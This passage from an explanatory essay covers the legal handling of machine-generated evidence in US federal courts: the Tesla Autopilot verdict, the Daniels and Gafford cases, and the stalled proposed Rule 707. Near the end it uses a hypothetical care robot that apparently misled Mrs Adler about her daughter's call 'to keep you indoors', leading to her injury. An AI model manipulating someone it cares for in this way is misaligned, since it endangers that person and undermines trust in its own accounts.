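Cases about machines that act in the world have relied on records and human witnesses. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. Salvini and colleagues fear this kind of problem when the manufacturer is also a party to the case. An explanation from the car would have been of limited use without independent access to that computer.

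Roth discusses two other cases in her January 2026 testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the evidence rules for US federal courts. In *United States v. Daniels* (2023), prosecutors wanted a non-expert to present data extracted from a phone. An FBI examiner said that anyone could learn the basics in about five minutes, because "The software does all the work." The judge refused to allow it. But in *United States v. Gafford* (2025), an appeals court allowed a non-expert witness to describe how she had used an Apple AirTag to track undelivered mail to a postal worker's house.

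### Proposed Rule 707

The *Daniels* case worries Roth because lawyers could avoid the usual checks on expert evidence by leaving out the expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Roth explains that a party presenting the software's conclusion without an expert may need to show only that the conclusion is relevant and comes from a process that produces accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate can be enough to show that the process produces accurate results.

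Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to the machine's output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft in August 2025, then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some critics thought the rule was premature, and many objected that "machine-generated" evidence could cover output from almost any device. Roth supported an amended version but thought it reasonable to wait a year or two.

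On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to send it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Jesse Furman (2026), sets out the new text. It covers only evidence produced by artificial intelligence, and would require a party to notify the other side before using it. Ordinarily the party would also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

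The committee that supervises the rules took no action in June either, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that a meeting with technical experts and lawyers is due on 15 October 2026, partly to discuss whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

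The draft's explanatory note has some good advice for anyone assessing a robot's account. Under the note, judges should ask what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find its method unreliable, unless an expert can show how its makers trained it and that it makes few errors.

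But the rule might not cover a robot's explanation of its own behaviour, because the rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. A human carer needs no expertise to tell the court why he mentioned Mrs Adler's daughter. One could reply that the robot's explanation is a program's analysis of its records, which would require an expert if a person did it. The draft doesn't settle this, although a machine's account of its own reasons is among the hardest of its claims to check.

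Suppose Mrs Adler sues over her wrist in an American federal court. Her lawyer could first prove what the robot told her about her daughter's call. Nobody would have to trust the robot for this, because the lawyer is only showing what Mrs Adler heard before she hurried to her room. But the robot's later explanation, "I said it to keep you indoors," helps her only if it is true. The home could object that the robot's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable, but it would then have to explain why it lets the robot give them to residents.
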